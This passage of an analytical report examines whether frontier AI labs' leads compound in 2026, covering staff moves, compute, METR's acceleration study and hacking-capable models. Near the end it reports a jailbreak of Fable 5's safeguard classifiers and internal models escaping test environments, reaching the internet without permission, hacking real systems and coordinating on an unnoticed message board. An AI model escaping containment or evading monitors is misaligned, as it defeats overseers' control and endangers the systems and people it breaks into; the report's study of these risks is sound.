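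Staff moves don't match the rankings either. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, although OpenAI led the ECI for about nine of those twelve months. Researchers may judge model quality for themselves, though. In January, FutureSearch thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was probably the best model overall, while it scored about five points below GPT-5.2 Pro on the ECI.

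People give mixed reasons. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from rivals, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration over where Google stood in the AI race. That frustration is the most direct evidence that position matters to staff. But DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research and concentrated on improving Gemini, and one former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly expected to build products.

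Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) also lists computing power, influence over what a company builds, and the freedom to choose a technical approach among the reasons AI staff choose an employer. It reports that Amodei has worried about people joining Anthropic for the money and not the mission. According to OODA Loop, he had earlier refused to match Meta's offers, saying that this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. Most of Anthropic's staff stayed anyway, which suggests that the mission mattered to some degree, though shares in a fast-growing company would also have given them a reason to stay.

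Some people move repeatedly between AI companies. Luke Metz, for example, left OpenAI for the startup Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in 2026, and joined Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

Records of job offers, especially refused ones, could show how much each reason matters to researchers choosing an employer, which interviews can't. If researchers prefer to work for the top-ranked company, a company should need to pay less to hire the same people in the months after it takes first place.

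### How Meta caught up

Meta spent more after it fell behind. If resources followed rank, falling behind should have made it ever harder for a company to recover. Meta fell a long way behind with Llama 4 in April 2025, and a year later its best public model was about 25 ECI points below the leader, equivalent to more than a year and a half of progress. In summer 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple to staff a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

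The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as the first step in a planned series. Muse Spark scored 154.6 on the ECI, compared with 157.9 for the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro. Another model had first passed 154.6 in December 2025, so Meta was about four months behind. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claimed that the next model in the family led on agent tasks.

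Meta's low rank probably led it to invest more in AI. It could do this because it earns its money from advertising, and a bad model didn't reduce that income much. This kind of feedback narrows the gap between companies, unlike the feedback loops in the argument for permanent leads. It only works for companies with another source of money or patient investors.

It is harder to say how much the new staff contributed, because Meta also had a huge stock of chips and a year of other companies' published methods to learn from. Twelve days after Muse Spark, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.4. Moonshot had far less money, so a company could get most of the way back to the frontier without Meta's pay offers. On this comparison, Meta's extra spending bought about three points, though it may also have prepared Meta for later models that Moonshot could not afford to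 train.

Meta's recovery has not kept some researchers from leaving either. Axios reports that several of Meta's most sought-after recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, another leading researcher, waited until Meta had successfully launched Muse before leaving. These are individual cases, but they fit Meta's low retention rate in the SignalFire data.

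### Who gets the computing power

Computing power seems to follow money that companies already have or can raise. FutureSearch ranked five American developers on both models and computing power in about January 2026:

| Company | Rank on models | Rank on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 |
| Google | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 |

These are one forecaster's judgments, and five companies are too few for a correlation to mean much. Still, the order makes sense. Google and Meta could pay for data centres out of their other businesses, and xAI had investors willing to fund its own. OpenAI, which led the ECI for the first five months of 2026, and Anthropic, which FutureSearch ranked first on models, both relied on other companies' computers. Meta's planned spending has since grown to more than $600 billion in the United States over three years, according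 to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026), much more than the income from its models could have justified.

More computing power doesn't guarantee a better model either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, about 7.6 times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later. GPT-5 still scored higher, at 150 to Grok 4's 147.1. Epoch labels both compute estimates speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for GPT-5 to have used more computing power than Grok 4.

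First place didn't remove OpenAI's worries about paying for computing capacity. In the spring of 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro had just extended OpenAI's ECI lead, Axios cited a report that the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether it could fund future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster. Such contracts commit a company to long-term payments, so its ability to fund them depends on expected revenue over the whole term, and a few weeks in first place add little to that.

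The strong release of Kimi K3 could eventually bring Moonshot more computing power, but demand exceeded the company's capacity within days, and it had to pause new subscriptions. A stock market listing could pay for more chips, and the model's popularity would presumably help Moonshot sell shares. Moonshot had only reached third place, though, so the benefit came from being close to the leaders at a lower price.

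Nobody has published the data needed to tell these explanations apart, which would show when each company signed its computing contracts, how much capacity they covered, and when that capacity arrived. If rank brings computing power, companies should sign larger contracts in the months after taking the lead than equally well-funded rivals do. If computing power depends on the money companies already had, contract sizes should follow funding rounds and advertising profits, and changes at the top of the leaderboard should make no difference.

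## Whether leads have begun to compound, for companies and countries

Money, staff and computing power have not closely followed first place on benchmarks, so the feedback loops through investors and customers look weak. Nearly all the extreme outcomes in Sytsma's model came from a different loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In the autumn of 2026, outsiders got an unusually close look at that loop inside a leading company.

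### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was helping. METR staff did the study from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people did the work and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

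Anthropic showed the team test scores for unreleased models, training measurements, figures on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. The team worked from records and interviews and, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear goals and results that can be checked. The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

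| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence it could not publish | about 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise it) |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how much the tasks vary in difficulty gives figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the benchmark scores alone are fairly weak evidence of it. METR's judgment depends heavily on what it saw in private.

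Zinner (2026) writes in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that Anthropic's technical reports had suggested the company got a one-time boost from one exceptional model, Claude Mythos Preview. A boost like that widens a lead once, and rivals can then close it at their usual speed, whereas a permanently faster pace widens the lead every month.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still believe in a single jump. Newer internal models make that much harder to believe, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR drew a similar conclusion, but noted that an unusually slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later pace look faster than it is.

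METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. With much less confidence, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and it thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training by itself, though staff described early signs of it doing so.

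Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR said that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

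METR reports that Anthropic's stated reason for the removals was that the details were confidential and could help its competitors go faster. If that is right, part of Anthropic's advantage consists of ideas that rivals could use as soon as they learned them. A lead based on such ideas can grow only while they stay secret.

### How a doubling could hide a tenfold speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the algorithms use that power. Growth in computing power has not sped up, so the whole acceleration must come from better algorithms.

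Suppose computing power and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while computing power still contributes one, algorithms would have to contribute three, or improve three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of the work, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for this, Cotra roughly estimates that the same speedup takes ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that their best internal model made them about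 12 times faster, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The same reasoning shows how little a better research assistant may widen a lead. Leaving out the growing difficulty of ideas, and supposing that computing power and algorithms used to contribute equally,

overall speed-up = (1 + √(speed-up of researchers' work)) / 2

Speeding up researchers' work tenfold makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, and a fivefold speed-up makes it about 1.6 times as fast. A company whose AI sped up its researchers twice as much as a rival's AI did would therefore progress only 1.3 times as fast as the rival. That advantage was just enough to keep the lead from shrinking in the earlier example, where copying closed a tenth of a three-month gap each month.

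Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more and more as it improves, and says that if this speedup compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This concerns how fast the whole field could move, but whether one company would pull ahead of the others depends on how much AI help each has.

### A threshold that Anthropic met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that produces two years' worth of progress in one year. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) follows the company's statements about it through three versions of the documents it filed to sell shares. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, judging by its general pace and the future models it expected,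 not by its current ones.

The policy allows this, because the threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further speed-up. The day before the November 10 filing, Anthropic published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

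There is good reason to count expectations, because test scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind them is over, and a company that waited for them would decide too late. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

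A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a result, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. It might also have business reasons for expecting a lot. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original filing as a plan built on AI that improves itself, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If Anthropic did fear losing to its rivals, it could hardly have been sure that its own lead was permanent.

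The threshold also affects Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous development while it has a significant lead. Once Anthropic has a model that meets the threshold, its duty to delay will depend on whether it thinks rivals are falling behind. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

### Ideas, chips and the money to buy them

Leads based on ideas should be easier to copy than leads based on chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of its training compute have usually been too high. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4,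 which never led the ECI.

Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with Cotra's reasoning, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A company could therefore train its models cheaply and still owe its lead to a very large supply of chips for experiments.

A company's success could most plausibly compound through its supply of chips. In January 2026, FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last of five American developers in computing power. By October, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and signed computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), the industry analyst Dylan Patel argues that the two companies can outbid everyone else for chips because they earn more from each one. Neither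 he nor Dwarkesh Patel could identify anything that would counter this centralisation.

That would be a compounding lead, but two companies would share it. It also comes from revenue, which Anthropic was already earning faster than OpenAI in months when OpenAI held first place. The forecast is only a few months old, and the computing power contracted for the future is not yet in use.

### The gap between the leading companies

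If one company's lead were compounding, the public gap to its closest rivals should widen. Comparing Epoch AI's published scores for the best model from each of the top three companies gives a rough check.

| Date | First | Gap to second company | Gap to third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI | about 1 point (Google) | about 5 points (Anthropic) |
| Early October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, tied | 0 | 3 points (Google) |
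| November 17, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, about level | about 0 | about 8 points (Google) |

The scores come from different versions of the scale, and the last row assumes that Gemini 4 Argon was still Google's best model. The gap to second place vanished, while the gap to third place grew from five points to eight. Measured in months, though, third place was closer. In December 2025, Anthropic's best public model was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. In November 2026, Google's 166 matched a score Anthropic had first reached on September 1, two and a half months earlier.

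The scores also suggest that both leaders sped up. Anthropic's best public model gained about 24 points in the year to November 2026, and OpenAI's gained about 19 in eleven months, or about 21 a year. The frontier's usual pace is 14 points a year. METR's estimate of 2 compares Anthropic only with its own past, so it does not mean that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as OpenAI.

Anthropic's public models were behind OpenAI's until June, so some of its acceleration may have been ordinary catching up. That would help explain why METR got a lower figure when it included every developer.

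A company could have a private lead that public scores don't show. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models months before their general release, and METR saw internal models that outsiders cannot test. But OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 in about a week, so whatever private lead Anthropic had in the spring did not prevent a tie in November. Nobody has done a similar study of OpenAI or Google, so it is impossible to say whose research is speeding up the most.

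### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's doubts

People who read the same evidence disagree about how soon the loop will become strong enough to matter. Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

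Mathematics was an important reason. Within about three years, AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability. Mathematicians want understanding, so a machine that only settles conjectures only partly satisfies them. But an AI company wants a training method that works, so a machine that tried thousands of ideas and kept the few that helped would be very useful to it.

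Patel also cites the companies' own figures. Anthropic said that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI the most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures suggest that both companies have a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which makes fast progress more likely and a runaway lead for either one less likely.

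Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop can sustain itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosts a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. They disagree about whether AI could keep finding much better ways to use a fixed stock of chips, fitting ten years of progress into perhaps six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

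METR's results have moved some people towards Kokotajlo's view. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, breaks the loop into steps in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). In his account, higher ECI scores provide more research labour, which increases total research effort, which raises scores again. He now thinks full automation will come much sooner than he had expected. He is also moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, even with no extra computing power.

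Results on tests that involve judgment support Erdil's view. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update on public models, included some open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research needs some of this judgment, for example to choose which direction to pursue. If AI can make up for weak judgment by running many more experiments, as Patel thinks, the companies with the most computing power would gain the most. Otherwise, the people who choose the experiments will keep limiting the pace at every company.

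### The lead between countries

The American lead over China has lasted much longer than any company's lead, but it has not clearly grown. Chinese models were about seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was four to six months behind on the ECI in July 2026. If the loop inside the leading American companies strengthened and its results stayed secret, that lag should eventually lengthen.

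Even then, a lead in months would not measure how much a country gains from AI. Suppose the best model saves a firm 10% of its costs, and a model seven months older saves 8%. If 30% of firms in the leading country use the best model, the average saving across all its firms is 3%. If 45% of firms in the other country use the older model, the average saving there is 3.6%. The country that is behind gains more, as Ding's theory would predict. A bigger difference between the models could reverse this, as could a task that only the better model can do.

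People can also run open-weight models outside the country that developed them. A firm in Brazil can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers and get the same model as a firm in Beijing. China may gain some influence and revenue from this, but much of the benefit goes to the users' countries. The rush for Kimi K3 in July was a sign of strong demand for a nearly leading model at a lower price.

Hardware is the more likely source of a growing national lead. Dylan Patel expects two American companies to own most of the world's computing power. American export controls on advanced chips also favor the United States by making it harder for Chinese developers to run experiments and serve customers. In Sytsma's model, hardware gaps kept some leads growing even without self-improving AI, so the controls make the most sense to a government that expects leads to compound. If leads stay a few months long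 and China can rent or smuggle chips, the controls may achieve much less.

They could also have a drawback. Patel, summarising the discussion with Erdil and Kokotajlo, writes that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty. Holding a rival back gives the leader more time to be careful, but it may also make the rival less willing to agree to be careful at the same time.

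### What compounding would look like

The clearest sign that leads have begun to compound would be followers falling further behind with each of several consecutive releases, measured with the same method on the same private tests. One long lag means little, because the lags of open-weight releases have varied widely, with no clear trend. If lags vary at random, the chance of several consecutive increases is easy to calculate.

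| Successive lags, each longer than the last | Chance if there is no trend |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 |
| 4 | 1 in 24 |
| 5 | 1 in 120 |

Four lags, each longer than the last, would therefore be fairly strong evidence that a lead is compounding if they came from a single follower chosen in advance. At least one of three followers would show this pattern by chance about 12% of the time, so when watching several, it should appear at more than one company. Moonshot's lag recently shrank by a month between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

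The lag also has to grow in months, not only in points, and outsiders should measure it from the day a model is ready for use inside a company. For Anthropic, METR used the day most employees got access to a model. If OpenAI, Google and one or two Chinese developers disclosed that date for each of their models, outsiders could compare the companies without waiting for releases.

Companies have begun to share some internal measurements. After OpenAI published its perplexity losses, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's. These figures could show whether one company is improving faster than another at the first stage of training, if both companies measured them on the same text. They would not reflect any lead from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

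Moonshot has recently released a major model about every hundred days, so collecting four release lags would take about ten months. On Cotra's simplest extrapolation, superintelligence could arrive in roughly the same time. Repeating METR's study at several companies at once would show much sooner whether one of them was speeding up more than the rest.

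## Whether danger comes from the leader or from the followers

If leads last only a few months, any dangerous skill that one company's AI acquires will soon be available from other companies. A leading company may be the first to build a model that can break into computer systems. Some months later, a follower may publish an open-weight model that can do the same, and anyone can then run it unsupervised. A company's models can also cause harm before release, during training or testing. The best evidence on these risks comes from hacking, because AI became much better at it in 2026 and the US government stepped in.

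### The first models that could out-hack most experts

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release it publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker break into a system or crash it. In a few weeks, it had found thousands that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

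Attackers could also use such a model to find flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to organisations that would fix the flaws they found. These were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million worth of use.

Public rankings did not show this in advance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led the ECI that day, and Mythos Preview had no ECI score. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began its tests in 2023. So two companies made a big advance in the same month, and the advance would have come in April even if either company had not existed.

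Software makers soon began to report far more flaws. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 high- or critical-severity flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview probably caused much of the increase in disclosed flaws, since Anthropic's partners were using it to look for them that spring. GPT-5.5 and other new models may also have contributed. The flaws were already in the software, and an organisation that discloses one has usually fixed it or is about to, so a high count is good news for anyone who installs the fixes. It also shows roughly how many flaws an attacker with the same model could have found first.

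### The US government's block on Fable 5

Anthropic released its next model in two versions on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners, while Claude Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and anyone could buy it. Fable 5's main safeguard against being used for hacking was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic made them block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

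Three days later, the US government imposed export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to a technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of this kind of export control. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method exposed only routine defensive abilities, and that several weaker models found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. The administration instead said, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

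Anthropic's account is more specific, and other researchers could repeat its tests, but the company was defending its own product. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after an interruption of 18 days according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The decision fits either account, because the government could have been responding to a repaired safeguard or to evidence that the problem was never serious.

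Fable 5 was a top-ranked model when this happened. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists it as first at launch on the Artificial Analysis index and in cybersecurity tests. But first place doesn't explain the government's decision. GPT-5.6 was behind Fable 5 on the ECI, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The models' capabilities, and whether their safeguards worked, seem to have mattered more than their rank.

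Anthropic has since proposed rating methods of evading safeguards by four criteria, including how far a method takes a user beyond existing tools. By that criterion, a leader's model is most dangerous when it is new. A method that unlocked Mythos-level hacking in June would have rated very high, but it would rate low after the release of an open-weight model that could do the same things without safeguards.

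### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI compared open-weight and closed models in July 2026, using 70 separate hacking tasks and several simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model to an earlier closed model that did about as well:

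| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Separate tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Separate tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated attack | Just under 7 months |

The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it seems to have shrunk. But Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October, when the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The two groups use different tests, so these figures don't show whether the gap has started to grow again. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly worse than the strongest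 closed American models.

Half a year is a long lag at the current rate of progress. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. That time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models are 5.7 months behind the leading models, so they can complete tasks about half as long.

An attacker using an open-weight model could make up for its lag behind the leader's model by using more tokens. When Lyptus raised the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, as much as ten months of progress would bring. If open-weight models gain as much from a higher limit, an attacker who used five times as many tokens could do better than someone running the leader's model at the lower limit.

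Open-weight models also cost less to run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

The biggest difference is in control. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide within a day, but no company or government could do that to GLM-5.2. Its developer can't monitor the people who run it or ban those who misuse it, and AISI says users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The safeguards that remained in the open-weight models barely slowed AISI's testers.

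Cheap hardware spreads a capability further, because a criminal who runs a model at home doesn't need a hosting company that might notice the misuse. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics cards are at most a year behind the frontier, and it had not updated that finding by late November 2026. If it still holds, a good home computer can now run a model about as capable as GPT-5.2 Pro, the ECI leader in December 2025.

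Hacking ability may take longer to reach home computers than Epoch's finding suggests, because that finding was about general performance. DeepSeek's small distilled models kept up much better in mathematics than in science. A long attack requires broad knowledge of many systems and steady work over many steps, which is probably harder to fit into a small model than competition mathematics.

### How much time defenders get

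AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers can run something equally good. For Mythos Preview, the timeline looks roughly like this:

| Date | Who could use AI with roughly this hacking ability |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic's staff |
| By April 7, 2026 | More than 50 organisations that Anthropic chose |
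| October 2026 to February 2027 | Anyone with a powerful server, if open-weight models take 6 to 10 months |
| April 2027 | Anyone with a good home computer, if Epoch's one-year finding applies to hacking |

The dates for open-weight models are projections. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, passed Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, but that index measures general ability. Epoch AI estimated the general gap in early 2026 at four months, two or three months shorter than the lag in hacking. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is an extra two or three months behind in hacking, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would arrive in about January or February.

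Open-weight models could also take longer to reproduce the jump in April. AISI warns that its figures come from models matching the frontier of February 2026 and earlier, and are not a prediction of how fast that will happen.

Defenders need this time because, after someone finds a flaw, it still has to be fixed and the fix installed. Suppose a software company with early access to a new model finds a flaw in the first month and releases a fix in the third. A hospital that installs updates every six months may not have the fix until the ninth month. If an open-weight model that can find the flaw comes out after seven months, the hospital could be exposed for up to two months. If the open-weight model comes out after four months, the hospital could be exposed for up to five. If it comes out after ten, the hospital would already have the fix.

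Attackers may not have to wait for the open-weight model to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that AI can turn published security fixes into working attacks before users receive the update. Releasing 1,500 fixes in one month therefore protects organisations that install them quickly but may endanger those that don't. Faster updates could help the slower organisations more than a longer lag between leading and open-weight models would.

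The leader can give defenders more time by letting them use a new model early. In October, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives security professionals access to its best models with fewer blocked requests. The export controls reduced that time, because Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, about 7% of a six-and-a-half-month window.

Defenders can also use open-weight models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many of them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

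Delangue is right that a single defence can protect many users, but only after they adopt it. Papadatos' objection is therefore strongest for hospitals, small firms and others that update slowly, and much weaker for a company like Hugging Face, which has skilled staff and could use GLM-5.2 during the attack.

Who holds the top spot makes little difference to the spread of hacking ability. Followers will eventually match what the frontier models can do, and how soon depends on how far behind they are. If OpenAI had announced a model like Mythos Preview on April 7 and Anthropic had followed two weeks later, open-weight developers would have had about the same distance to cover. A government that regulated only the top-ranked model would also miss open-weight models, which are the hardest to control. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary system for reviewing closed models reportedly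 does not cover them.

### When unreleased models cause harm

The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking skills. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that OpenAI had been training models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and that OpenAI noticed this only after the break-in. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

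Being a few months behind the frontier evidently did not make a company's internal models safe. CyberScoop reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies were found to have escaped their test environments, and some had hacked into real systems while pursuing a task. Meta had never led the ECI, and its Muse Spark was about four months behind the frontier when it came out in April.

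A model has to be good at hacking before it can break out of a test, so capability matters up to a point. By the summer of 2026, several companies had models that were good enough. Beyond that point, the danger probably depends most on how well a company isolates and monitors its models and how quickly it notices problems. Counting incidents wouldn't show which company does this best, because a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

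Holding back a model can therefore reduce one danger and increase another. A model that stays private can't help criminals unless they steal it, but it may spend longer inside the company, where staff test it and use it for research. Anthropic had Mythos-class models for about four months before the public could use one. It says it has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it did more testing and improved its monitoring.

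### What a six-week delay buys

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model, in its latest and largest attempt to give up some of its competitive position for safety. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting text. Amodei wrote on November 30 that Anthropic had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wants to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

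He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks was longer than Anthropic's public lead, since OpenAI had matched Fable 5.2 in about a week.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and safety. If they stay for only the six weeks, that is more than 11 person-years of work. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at catching misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

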